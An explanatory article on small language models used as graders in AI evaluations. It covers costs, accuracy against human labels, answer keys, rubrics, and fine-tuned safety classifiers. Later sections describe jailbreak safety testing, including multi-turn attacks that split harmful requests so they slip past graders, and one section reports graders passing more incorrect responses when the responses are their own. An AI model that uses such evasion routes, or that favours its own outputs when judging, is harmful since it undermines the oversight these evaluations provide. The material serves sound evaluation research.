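# Smaller Language Models as Evaluation Graders: Reliability, Statistical Power and Overfitting

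## What a model grader does and why a smaller one is used

To evaluate a language model, researchers give it a fixed set of questions or tasks, score each response and report the average. A few lines of code can score an answer that is a letter or a number, but someone has to read a paragraph of medical advice or a folder of program code, and human readers are slow and expensive. Many evaluations therefore use a second language model, called a grader (also *judge* or *autorater* in the literature), which takes the response and some instructions and returns a label or a score.

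Model graders can also be expensive, because a large evaluation can need hundreds of thousands of labels and the best commercial models cost about eighty times as much to run as the cheapest. Many evaluators therefore use a small grader, meaning one much cheaper to run than the best available, although it is less accurate.

### From a question to a score

HAERAE-Vision is a benchmark of 653 questions with photographs from Korean online forums. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2026) describes one test item in which a forum user has circled a device above a car's steering wheel and asks what it is for. The system under test receives the photograph and the question and writes a response. The grader receives that response with a checklist of two criteria: whether it identifies the device as a driver monitoring system, and whether it explains that the device checks for drowsiness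 and distraction.

The grader here is GPT-5-Mini, a smaller sibling of OpenAI's GPT-5. For each criterion it returns 1 (met), 0.5 (partly met) or 0 (not met), copies out the line of the response that supports the mark, and adds a short justification. Suppose a response describes a camera that detects when the driver is nodding off, but never names the system. A grader might give 0.5 for the name and 1 for the explanation, so the response earns 0.75. The benchmark score averages these marks over all questions:

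$$q_i = \frac{r_{i1} + r_{i2} + \dots + r_{ik_i}}{k_i}, \qquad S = \frac{q_1 + q_2 + \dots + q_N}{N}$$

where *r<sub>ij</sub>* is the mark on criterion *j* of question *i*, *k<sub>i</sub>* the number of criteria for that question, *q<sub>i</sub>* the mark for the question as a whole, *N* the number of questions and *S* the benchmark score. Averaging inside each question first keeps a question with five criteria from counting five times as much as a question with one.

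Preparing the checklist in advance leaves the grader much less to do. Choi and colleagues had another model, o4-mini, turn each forum answer into one to five criteria, and seven native Korean speakers then rewrote the unclear ones and removed the unsound ones. The grader, GPT-5-Mini, scored 45.2% when it answered the questions itself, below GPT-5 (48.0%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (48.5%), both of which it grades. It can plausibly grade stronger models because finding the words "driver monitoring system" in a paragraph is easier than recognising the device in a photograph. The case for small graders depends heavily on checking being easier than answering, and how much easier it is varies between tasks.

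### Matching, applying a rubric, choosing

The gap in difficulty between answering a question and grading the answer is probably widest when the grader has an answer key. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) contains 2,500 expert-written questions, multiple-choice or short-answer, each with a known solution that is easy to verify. A grader for such a test is given the question, the key and the response, and decides only whether the final answer matches the key. This mostly doesn't require the specialist knowledge needed to answer the question. A language model can also accept "0.75" where the key has "3/4", which a program that compares strings would reject.

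A rubric is a list of criteria that a response should meet, and the grader decides on each one. HAERAE-Vision's checklists are small rubrics. HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI published in 2025, uses physicians' criteria to grade answers in health conversations, and some of these criteria describe things a good answer leaves out. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applies the same method to 3,474 of the AI-written summaries that Google shows for medical searches. Its rubrics contain 28,962 criteria for content to include and 12,218 for content to avoid. A grader that too readily finds content in a text would raise the score on the first kind of criterion and lower it on the second. Some criteria only require the grader to find a phrase, while others require medical judgement.

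In a pairwise comparison, the grader sees one question and two responses and picks the better response. Averaging these choices gives a win rate. The grader usually has no answer key or list of criteria, so it must supply any knowledge the choice requires. Because graders tend to favour one position, evaluators often run every pair twice with the order of the responses swapped, which doubles the cost.

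### Labels, right and wrong

Evaluators check a grader by comparing its labels with reference labels, which are the labels they treat as correct. A reference label usually comes from a human expert or an answer key. Experts disagree, so it is not certain to be correct. For *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, two physicians marked 911 items with identical wording and gave the same label on 75.6% of them. The reference labels come from adjudication between the two physicians.

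A strong grader is the more accurate and more expensive grader that evaluators compare a small one against. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) uses the terms "weak" and "strong" raters, and its strong rater can be a larger model, a model with tools or more time to reason, a human, or an expert human. A model that is the strong grader in one comparison can therefore be the weak one in another.

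Take 100 invented responses, of which 60 are correct according to the reference labels:

| | Grader marks correct | Grader marks incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference label: correct | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Reference label: incorrect | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 62 | 38 | 100 |

The agreement rate is the share of responses on which the two labels match, (54 + 32) / 100 = 86%. Sensitivity is the share of truly correct responses that the grader marks correct, 54 / 60 = 90%. Specificity is the share of truly incorrect responses that the grader marks incorrect, 32 / 40 = 80%.

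An agreement rate alone can be very misleading. If 90 of the 100 responses had been correct and the grader had passed all 100, its agreement rate would have been 90%, higher than in the table, but its specificity would have been zero. Some statistical measures subtract the agreement expected by chance. An accurate overall score can also hide errors. In the table, the grader's score of 62% is close to the true score of 60%, yet it graded 14 responses incorrectly. The eight undeserved passes and six undeserved failures nearly cancelled out, which may not happen with the next system.

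### What "small" covers

The word "small" covers three different kinds of grader. One kind is open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone with suitable hardware can run them. An evaluator who hosts such a model pays for computing time instead of a fee per label, and can keep the same grader unchanged for years.

Others are the cheap tiers of commercial families, such as OpenAI's Luna and Anthropic's Haiku. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna* page describes that model as built for cost-sensitive, high-volume work and roughly equivalent to what the company earlier called "nano". Neither company publishes parameter counts for these models, so "small" here refers to their low price.

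Fine-tuned classifiers are models trained further on labelled examples of a single grading task, which is all they do. They can be tiny. OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning service and has closed it to new users, so a team starting on such a grader now would more likely train an open-weight model. A few evaluators use something smaller still, and Angelopoulos and colleagues count even a hand-written rule as a possible weak rater.

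### The price of 100,000 labels

Commercial developers charge by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. OpenAI charges one rate for the tokens a model reads and a higher rate for those it writes. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, the company's most capable generally available model for technical work costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* page lists the cheap tier at $0.10 and $0.50 for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. OpenAI's prices have converged on the same figures. Its price list shows $0.10 and $0.50 for GPT-6 Luna, and its top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, costs $8 and $40, as the software developer Simon Willison noted in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (2026).

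Assume that each grading call reads 2,000 tokens (instructions, question, response, key or criterion) and writes 300 (a brief justification and the label). For 100,000 responses that comes to 200 million tokens read and 30 million written. The top model costs 200 × $8 + 30 × $40 = $2,800. The cheap tier costs 200 × $0.10 + 30 × $0.50 = $35. Other ways of grading move both figures a long way:

| Grading 100,000 responses | Top model | Cheap tier |
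|---|---|---|
| One call each, 300 tokens written | $2,800 | $35 |
| One call each, with 2,000 more tokens of reasoning | $10,800 | $135 |
| Twelve criteria each, one call per criterion, 300 tokens written | $33,600 | $420 |

Twelve criteria is a realistic number, since it is the median in *Does the Citation Matter?*, where each of the 41,180 criteria went to the grader as a separate request. A total of 100,000 responses is also realistic. Choi and colleagues tested 45 models and ran every question three times, which makes about 88,000 responses on the original questions alone.

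The ratio is 80 to 1 in every row because both of the top model's rates are eighty times the cheap tier's. It holds only if the two models write the same amount. OpenAI notes that higher reasoning effort doesn't change the price per token but can increase the number of tokens, so a small grader set to reason at length loses some of its cost advantage. Discounts can lower a small grader's cost, and Anthropic takes up to half off the Haiku price for work submitted in batches.

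The price difference matters more when an evaluation runs often. Grading 1,000 responses once with the top model costs $28 on the first row's assumptions, so there is little financial reason to accept a worse grader. A team that grades 100,000 responses for each of fifty versions of a system would pay $140,000 with the top model and $1,750 with a smaller one. Human grading is impractical at this volume, because at one minute per response, one person would need nearly 1,700 hours to grade a single version.

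### Cheaper graders in published evaluations

PaperBench, a clear example of this trade-off, tests whether an AI agent can replicate a machine-learning paper from scratch. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) found in *PaperBench* that an expert needed tens of hours to grade one attempt. They wrote the rubrics with the papers' own authors. Each rubric is a tree. Its lowest-level criteria, which total 8,316 across 20 papers, are graded pass or fail, and each higher node's score is the weighted average of the nodes beneath it. For every criterion, the model grader reads the paper, the whole rubric and the ten submission files it has ranked most relevant.

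Starace and colleagues compared several OpenAI models as graders against labels from human experts. They report F1, a figure between 0 and 1 that combines sensitivity with the share of the grader's passes that are deserved. Random marking scored 0.49. The large reasoning model o1 scored 0.84. The smaller o3-mini scored 0.83 at about $66 per submission and became the default grader. GPT-4o cost $120 but scored only 0.73, so price is a poor guide to accuracy. They also did not choose the cheapest model, GPT-4o-mini, which cost $8 but scored 0.59, not far above random marking.

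Later users of HealthBench have introduced cheaper graders. The original grader is GPT-4.1, and *Does the Citation Matter?* keeps both that model and OpenAI's grading prompt unchanged. *MeditronFO* (2026), which concerns language models for clinical use, substitutes Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model with 31 billion parameters. On 29,511 judgements that physicians had also made, Gemma's F1 (averaged over "met" and "not met") was 0.698, while the physicians scored 0.672 when each was measured against the others. *Does the Citation Matter?* reports an F1 of 0.707 for GPT-4.1 on a sample of 3,000 of the same judgements, so Gemma scores about 0.01 lower on this measure.

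Two graders can agree with physicians about equally often and still give the same system different scores. Gemma was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on criteria specific to one conversation and stricter on the 34 criteria that many conversations share. *MeditronFO* therefore compares models only under a single grader and does not compare its scores with published HealthBench results.

*JHealthBench-L* uses a rule to choose the grader. Candidates must first be non-inferior, meaning close enough in accuracy to the most accurate one that the difference does not matter. Among those that pass, a model running on the laboratory's own machines takes priority, followed by the commercial model with the lowest price per judgement. Putting accuracy before cost seems right, provided that the check against physicians is good enough to tell the candidates apart.

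An evaluator who saves money by using a smaller grader still has to check whether its labels are correct for the task and the systems being tested, and how precise the resulting score is. Averaging over 100,000 cheap labels reduces random error but does not change the grader's systematic error. If developers then use the score to choose or train systems, the evaluator also has to check whether gains in the score come from better responses or from responses that the grader wrongly passes.

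## How grading accuracy depends on model size and on the task

Larger models usually grade more accurately, but the advantage is small when the grader only compares a response with an answer key or looks for something plainly visible in the text. The advantage grows when the grader must work out what a correct response would be. A small grader with a good answer key can be more accurate than a much larger one without it.

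### Graders of different sizes on the same responses

In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) tested 37 general-purpose models as graders on 534 items in eight sets. The open-weight models ranged from 125 million to 70 billion parameters. Six sets ask whether a response contains something undesirable, such as personal information or instructions for a crime. The other two ask whether two statements mean the same thing and whether an answer is correct according to a supplied reference. The grader returns one of two verdicts with an explanation. One human annotator provided all the reference labels.

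Biskupski and Kleber eliminated models in stages. Graders first had to return their verdicts in JSON, a machine-readable text format, in at least 90% of trials. Almost every model of 1.5 billion parameters or fewer failed this. The next stage tested accuracy on about 30 items per set. Models of up to 9 billion parameters needed an average F1 of 0.85, while larger and commercial models needed more than 0.9. Among models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, only Qwen2.5 7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, remained. Gemma 2 27B and the 47-billion-parameter Mixtral were also eliminated, despite their size.

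Of the twelve models given the full test, GPT-4o did best, with an F1 of 0.96. Biskupski and Kleber conclude that several open models of 32 billion parameters or more track human judgement well, as do a few smaller ones such as Qwen2.5 14B. This does not make 32 billion a general threshold.

The reference labels come from one person, and some sets are tiny, such as the 34 items for jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training). Most of the items require recognising harmful content, which takes little specialist knowledge. Qwen2.5 7B also explained its verdicts less well than larger models did, writing a high-quality explanation for 80 to 86% of the responses Biskupski and Kleber inspected, compared with up to 98% for GPT-4o and the reasoning model QwQ-32B.

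The smallest graders can be no more accurate than guessing. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) tested three small Qwen3 models on RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. Each model graded every pair in both orders, so guessing would score 50%.

| Type of pair | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 64% | 86% | 95% |
| Hard chat | 45% | 47% | 60% |
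| Safety | 48% | 72% | 84% |
| Reasoning | 52% | 66% | 77% |

On ordinary chat, the 1.7B model's accuracy is within nine points of the 4B model's. On hard chat, where the two responses differ subtly or the better-written one is less correct, the 1.7B model scores slightly below chance. The 0.6B model scores near or below chance on everything except ordinary chat.

A bigger model from the same company is not always a better grader. In *More Human, More Efficient*, Wang and Lee (2026) collected seven responses to each of 97 questions about the Singapore Prison Service, and experts scored each response on six criteria from −2 to 2. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement with the experts was poor for GPT-5-nano (0.11), GPT-5-mini (0.25) and the larger GPT-5.2-chat (0.21). Wang and Lee argue for small open models instead, partly because a 1.7B model they fine-tuned on expert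 scores reached 0.58. They also say that open models are cheap and stable, and that evaluators can keep sensitive text in-house.

### Grading without an answer key

The gap between the best and worst graders varies widely from test to test. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), the scores of 21 graders span 13.5 points on open-ended conversations and 60.4 points on JudgeBench, a set of difficult response pairs with verifiable answers.

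The likely reason is that a grader without an answer key must solve at least part of the problem. Models that answer well tend to grade well. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) ranked 15 models by the quality of their answers and by the quality of their judgements, using GPT-4o's preferences as the standard for both. The correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.84 to 0.97 across three sets of instructions. This doesn't establish that being able to answer a particular question helps a model grade it, because better models might be better at both tasks in general.

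*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested the connection question by question. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers, spending about an hour on each. One question concerns a two-year telephone lease that starts in April 2023, with payments of $3,000, $9,000 and $9,000. The worked answer spreads the total evenly at $10,500 a year, so the expense for the nine months in 2023 is $7,875. A response that reports the $3,000 actually paid that year could read just as fluently, and a grader would need to know some accounting to reject it.

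Krumdick and colleagues added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older benchmark. GPT-4 had written its reference answers, and 15 were wrong or badly reasoned, so the team corrected those 15 first. Six models, from Gemma 2 2B to GPT-4o, then answered all 200 questions. Each of the 1,200 responses received three human judgements, and any error made the whole response incorrect. The analysis leaves out the 14% of cases without a clear consensus.

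Five of the six models then acted as graders; the sixth, Gemma 2 2B, could not keep to the output format. Graders could reason in writing before each verdict, and the final verdict was the majority of five attempts. People had already marked each grader's own answers, so Krumdick and colleagues could separate the questions a grader had answered correctly from those it had got wrong. They also varied whether the prompt included no reference answer, the grader's own answer, or the human-written one. The table gives agreement with the human labels as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

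| Grader | Its own answer to the question | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Correct | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| | Incorrect | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Correct | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| | Incorrect | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Correct | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| | Incorrect | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| Phi-4 14B | Correct | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
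| | Incorrect | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Correct | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| | Incorrect | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

Without a reference answer, every grader, including GPT-4o, graded poorly on questions it could not answer itself. Larger models grade better partly because they can answer more of the questions. GPT-4o answered 68% of the finance questions correctly, compared with 46% for Qwen2.5 7B. Qwen2.5 7B was also less accurate at grading the questions it could answer.

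The human-written reference raised kappa most where the grader had been wrong, from 0.16 to 0.81 for GPT-4o and from 0.08 to 0.56 for Qwen2.5 7B. Krumdick and colleagues note that Qwen2.5 7B with a human reference can grade the same responses better than GPT-4o without one. Many of these kappas have margins of error around 0.1, which could account for the differences between graders with similar scores but not for these increases.

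A further comparison varied the quality of the reference, using only questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. Across the five graders, kappa was 0.69 with human-written references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers after people had verified them. It was 0.46 with no reference and 0.50 with a reference taken from another question. Kappa fell to 0.21 when people had edited the reference to make it subtly wrong, because graders failed correct responses that disagreed with the reference. Graders occasionally identified the error and graded against the reference, but not often enough for an evaluator to rely on it.

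### Supplying an answer key

These results suggest a procedure that takes fairly little human work. A strong model drafts an answer to each question, a person checks and corrects it, and the grader receives the corrected answer alongside every response to that question. Each answer is checked only once, so a benchmark of 200 questions needs 200 checked answers however many systems it tests.

A reference answer can help a small grader even when another model wrote it. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* used references written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On reasoning pairs, they raised the 4B model's accuracy from 77% to 86% and the 1.7B model's from 66% to 74%. On hard chat, they raised the 4B model's accuracy from 60% to 70%. The longer prompt needed about 1.4 times the computation. The 0.6B model did not benefit on reasoning pairs (52% without the reference, 50% with it), presumably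 because comparing two long answers was too difficult for it.

Stronger graders can follow an answer key too closely. In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) studied tasks in which a system must call several software tools in a suitable order. A program scored each attempt against a verified solution, and six model graders, the smallest being the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS-20B, tried to reproduce those scores with and without the solution as a key. The key improved alignment with the program's scores for QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, but lowered it by 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.5 for GPT-5.4. Verma and colleagues attribute these drops to the two graders penalising workable sequences that differed from the key. In a control test on the harder tasks, a key from an unrelated task lowered Gemini's alignment as much as the correct key did. With the correct key, QwQ-32B's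 scores were usually the closest to the program's.

Without the key, the six graders were nearly equal on hard tasks. When they graded Llama 3.3 70B's attempts, for example, their alignment ranged only from 83.3% to 84.6%, with GPT-OSS-20B at 84.0%. These similar scores may reflect the prompt, which told graders to award full marks by default, rather than equal ability. On this measure, a grader that gave everything full marks would score exactly the average accuracy of the system it graded, so graders that mostly follow the default will score alike whatever their ability. Changing the default to half marks raised average alignment by 1 point or less for the three strongest systems and by 4.1 and 5.6 points for the two weakest.

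### Breaking the judgement into yes/no questions

Many open-ended tasks have no single correct answer, but an evaluator can still grade responses with a checklist instead of an overall score.

Fine distinctions are hard even for fairly large models. Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, had Qwen2.5 72B grade students' science answers using reference answers. Its accuracy fell from 76% with two labels to 57% with five. Some loss of accuracy is inevitable when there are more ways to be wrong, but kappa, which allows for chance agreement, also fell, from 0.51 to 0.34. The model most often confused "correct" and "partially correct" answers.

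Wei, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *RocketEval*, built a grading method around narrow questions. They trace the weakness of small graders mainly to an inability to analyse a response comprehensively, along with high uncertainty and sensitivity to position. Their method has three steps:

1. Create a checklist for each test question, setting out what to look for in a response to that question.
2. Have the small model answer each checklist item about the response.
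3. Combine the answers into a score, giving more weight to the items that best reproduce existing human labels.

With this method, scores from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 2B correlated with human preferences at 0.965, which is comparable to GPT-4o, and large evaluations cost less than a fiftieth as much. In Krumdick and colleagues' experiment, the 2B model from the same family could not keep to the required format, so task design seems to matter a great deal at this size. The third step needs some human labels, and a high correlation does not mean that the scores themselves are right.

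Written criteria help most when the hard part of grading is knowing what counts as a good answer. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, a short rubric raised the 4B model's accuracy on safety pairs from 84% to 95% and the 1.7B model's from 72% to 84%. The rubric spelled out what a proper refusal contains and warned against refusing harmless requests. On reasoning pairs, where the grader has to find the mistake, a rubric raised the 4B model's accuracy only from 77% to 79% and lowered the 1.7B model's from 66% to 63%.

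### Written reasoning before the verdict

A grader can also write out its analysis before giving a label. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* compared this with other aids on the same pairs. The figures below are for the 4B model, averaged over the four types of pair.

| Aid | Accuracy | Computation relative to no aid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 1.0 |
| Majority of several verdicts | 80.0% | 3.0 |
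| Seven worked examples in the prompt | 83.6% | 8.2 |
| Rubric | 84.0% | 1.3 |
| Reference answer from a stronger model | 85.3% | 1.4 |
| Written reasoning | 89.7% | 1.8 |

Reasoning gave the largest gain, mostly on the difficult pairs. It raised the 4B model's accuracy from 60% to 79% on hard chat pairs and from 77% to 96% on reasoning pairs. The model also gave the same verdict in both response orders 91% of the time, up from 83%. The 1.7B model with reasoning averaged 78%, close to the 4B model without it. The 0.6B model improved from 52% to 70% on reasoning pairs but stayed below chance on hard chat and safety.

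Reasoning can add more to the cost than the table suggests. A model uses about as much computation to read a token as to write one, but GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 cost five times as much per token written as per token read. At those prices, reasoning that multiplies computation by 1.8 could multiply the bill by up to about five. For an evaluator running an open model on its own hardware, the multiple would be closer to 1.8.

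Other experiments found much less benefit from reasoning. Wei and colleagues report that asking graders to reason step by step does not easily close the gap between small and large graders. Verma and colleagues switched QwQ-32B's reasoning on and off in 24 comparisons, and its alignment never changed by more than 0.3 points. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) even found fewer cases of extreme position bias when graders gave verdicts without reasoning.

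Differences in the models and the tasks probably explain much of the conflict. Alibaba trained the Qwen3 models to reason at length before answering, while prompting an ordinary small model to think step by step may do little more than lengthen its output. Matching tool calls against a list also takes less reasoning than finding an error in a proof. An evaluator could use a few hundred labelled responses to test whether the extra tokens are worth their cost.

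### Longer instructions

Evaluators often respond to a grader's mistakes by adding guidance to the prompt, but small models often can't use it. Biskupski and Kleber found that models of 32 billion parameters or more scored highest with the most elaborate prompt, which asked for step-by-step analysis. Most smaller open models did better with simpler prompts, although Qwen2.5 14B was again an exception. The elaborate prompt also caused formatting failures on the jailbreak items, which contain two exchanges each, and only 74 to 85% of outputs from models of up to 32 billion parameters had the right format. Asking a model to review its first verdict usually made the results worse, most of all for Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

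Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in an earlier experiment, *Judging the Judges*, in which models graded answers to trivia questions using four prompts of 45 to 301 tokens. As the prompts got longer, the best graders agreed slightly more with people, and the others agreed less.

Added text can also make large models grade less accurately. Wang and Lee used software to optimise a prompt with examples for GPT-4o, and the model's agreement with experts fell from 0.20 to 0.01. Added text does not always harm small models, as the safety rubric shows. Short criteria that settle a real ambiguity seem worth including, while general advice and long lists of examples need testing first.

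### Ranking systems and measuring them

Thakur and colleagues' experiment is also the source of an influential argument for small graders, that they can rank systems correctly even when their scores are wrong. Nine systems, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4 Turbo, answered 400 trivia questions. The graders were eleven language models and two simple string-matching programs, all with access to the reference answers. The task was clear enough that human graders agreed with their majority verdict 98.5% of the time.

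Agreement with human graders, corrected for chance in a way similar to kappa, was 0.96 for humans, 0.88 for Llama 3 70B, 0.87 for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.66 for Mistral 7B and 0.26 for Gemma 2B. Even the best graders' scores for some systems differed from the human scores by up to 5 points, and some graders with more than 90% raw agreement differed by over 10 points. Yet Mistral 7B ranked the nine systems in almost the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.98. A program that only checked whether the response contained a reference answer reached 0.99.

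A grader can rank systems correctly despite inaccurate scores if it makes similar errors on every system. Suppose it passes 95% of correct responses and 30% of incorrect ones. A system that is right 60% of the time then scores 0.95 × 60 + 0.30 × 40 = 69%, and one that is right 70% of the time scores 75.5%. Both scores are too high and the gap has shrunk from 10 points to 6.5, but the order is right. If the weaker system writes more persuasively and the grader therefore passes 50% of its incorrect responses, that system scores 77% and ranks first.

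Newer work supports the warning about absolute scores. *MeditronFO* found that Gemma and GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about equally often but differed in leniency. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 of 54 graders had scores that correlated with human scores at 0.80 or above, but only 27 of those also agreed with people on individual items about as well as people agreed with each other.

The evidence on ranking is more mixed. Wei and colleagues' correlation of 0.965 suggests that a 2B model can rank systems well when it has a checklist. But Krumdick and colleagues found that graders passed more incorrect responses when the responses were their own, especially without a human-written reference, and such uneven errors can reverse a ranking. Thakur and colleagues' systems differed widely in ability, yet many graders still struggled to tell the weaker ones apart. A developer choosing between two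 versions of one system usually faces a much smaller difference, so a high rank correlation across nine dissimilar systems is weak evidence that a grader will identify the better version.

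## Small graders fine-tuned for one task, and what happens when the data change

An evaluator who often grades the same kind of response can train a small model for that one task instead of writing instructions for a general-purpose model. The trained grader can match the accuracy of much larger models and cost much less. But it learns from particular questions and particular models' responses, and it often becomes less accurate when the questions or the models change.

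Much of the evidence comes from safety testing, in which researchers send a model requests that it should refuse, often disguised with jailbreaks, also called attacks. A grader then decides whether each response gives the harmful help requested, and the share of attempts that succeed is the attack success rate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) reports that submitting such material to commercial models for grading frequently led to account suspensions. Researchers can avoid this problem by running the grader on their own machines.

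### Training a small grader

Training a small grader starts with a set of labelled responses. People can label them, but stronger graders usually do this for large training sets. For *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) sent 9,968 questions to a pool of 16 models, using several kinds of attack, and collected 563,216 responses. Seven graders labelled each response harmful or safe, and the majority verdict became the training label.

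Fine-tuning then adjusts the model's parameters to bring its output closer to the labels. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *HarmMetric Eval*, had the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 answer "Yes" or "No" to the question of whether a response was harmful. Training reduced this loss:

$$L = -\left[\,y \log p_{\text{yes}} + (1-y)\log p_{\text{no}}\,\right]$$

where *y* is the label, from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful), and *p*<sub>yes</sub> and *p*<sub>no</sub> are the probabilities that the model's answer starts with "Yes" or "No". For a response with the label 1, the loss is 0.11 if the model puts 90% on "Yes" and 2.3 if it puts only 10% there, so confident mistakes cost the most.

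The trained model produces a probability, and the evaluator has to choose a threshold above which a response counts as harmful. A lower threshold catches more harmful responses but also flags more harmless ones, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls. Jeon and colleagues tried thresholds between 0.1 and 0.9 on validation data, which are labelled examples kept out of training.

Jeon and colleagues kept all responses to a question together when they split their data into training and test sets. The same question appears many times in the data, with responses from different models and under different attacks. If some of those responses had been in the training set and others in the test set, a grader could have done well by remembering which questions tend to get harmful responses. Jeon and colleagues also ran a final test on two benchmarks they had not used for training.

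### What a grader learns from its labels

A grader trained on other graders' labels also learns their errors and definitions. Jeon and colleagues' seven graders often disagreed, with a kappa of only 0.23 (in a version for more than two graders). Two of them used the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with different prompts, and their kappa was 0.03. Under one prompt, StrongREJECT, the model rates how specific and convincing a response is, while under the other it gives a safety verdict. A grader trained on the majority vote therefore learns a mix of several definitions of harmful.

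A grader can also learn the wrong thing from correct labels. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) studied graders that read the log of an AI agent's failed run and name the step that caused the failure. In one set of 311 runs, the benchmark's developers had created each failure by inserting an error. As a side effect, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the faulty step in 310 of them.

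Xu and Gao fine-tuned models with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters on these labels, training each twice. On tasks held out from training, the graders found the faulty step in 99.7 to 100% of runs, compared with 59% for GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning. Xu and Gao then added plausible reasoning after the error without changing the error itself. Accuracy fell by 98 and 99 points for the two 1.5B graders, and by 36 and 31 points for the two 8B graders. It had fallen by less than 5 points for the same 8B model before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned graders had mostly learned to pick the step where the reasoning stopped, and the held-out test could not reveal this because the reasoning in its runs also stopped at the error.

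### Small encoders, larger decoders and a classifier trained on 300 examples

Language models that write text are decoders, which produce one token at a time and base each token only on what came before. An encoder reads the whole text at once, in both directions. As a grader, it returns a single score instead of generating text, which makes it very fast. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned two encoders from the Ettin family, with 150 million and 400 million parameters, and compared them with larger graders on 42,899 new responses. In the table, precision is the share of a grader's flags that are correct.

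| Grader | Responses flagged | Sensitivity | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, AILuminate prompt | 5.1% | 79% | 74% | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o-mini, SorryBench prompt | 7.3% | 89% | 59% | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, JailbreakBench prompt | 3.1% | 51% | 78% | 0.62 |
| Ettin 150M, fine-tuned | 4.8% | 58% | 52% | 0.55 |
| Ettin 400M, fine-tuned | 13.4% | 85% | 30% | 0.45 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B, fine-tuned by Meta | 3.5% | 34% | 44% | 0.39 |
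| Claude Haiku 4.5, safety prompt | 25.1% | 99% | 19% | 0.32 |

Both encoders had a higher F1 than Llama Guard 4, which is at least thirty times their size, but three of the prompted graders did better still. The larger encoder's lower F1 seems to come mainly from its threshold. AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, is the probability that a grader scores a random harmful response above a random harmless one. It was nearly the same for the two encoders (0.94 for the smaller and 0.93 for the larger). But at the thresholds that had worked best on the validation data, the larger encoder flagged nearly three times as many of the new responses as the smaller one, most of them wrongly. A threshold may therefore need resetting when a grader is used on new data.

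These accuracy figures are hard to interpret. Jeon and colleagues say the reference labels apply to questions rather than individual responses, which would mean that a polite refusal of a harmful request counts as harmful. But the published rates imply that only about 5% of the responses were labelled harmful, which does not fit that description. Keeping only the responses on which the seven graders largely agreed raised both encoders' F1 to 0.80 or more. Jeon and colleagues take this as a sign that noisy labels are the main limit on accuracy, but the responses they dropped were probably also the hardest to grade.

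The 150M encoder's speed advantage doesn't depend on the labels. On a machine with eight graphics processors, it graded up to 245 responses a second, while Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters, graded 1.3. At the machine's price of $22 an hour, grading 100,000 responses would cost about $2.50 with the encoder and $470 with Llama Guard 4, compared with the $35 estimated earlier for a cheap commercial model. A fine-tuned classifier of Llama Guard 4's size is therefore not necessarily cheap to run, although better-optimised software would probably narrow the gap.

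The encoders also received only the final question and response. Some attacks split a harmful request into harmless-looking parts over several turns. The 150M encoder missed 51% of harmful responses to these attacks, and the 400M encoder missed 12%. Jeon and colleagues recommend encoders as a first filter, with a larger grader for difficult cases.

Yang and colleagues used far less training data. They counted a response as harmful only if it was unsafe, relevant to the request and useful to someone pursuing the request's aim. Prompted graders often ignored usefulness. With the JailbreakBench prompt, GPT-4o gave an average harmfulness score of 0.96 out of 1 to responses that agreed to help and then stopped, although the prompt included an instruction to treat such responses as safe.

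ROUGE, a decades-old word-matching measure, handled these empty responses better. The version that worked best measures the share of words in a harmful reference response that also appear in the tested response. Yang and colleagues therefore used ROUGE to produce training labels. They took the 100 responses with the highest ROUGE scores and the 100 with the lowest, added 100 with human labels, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on all 300.

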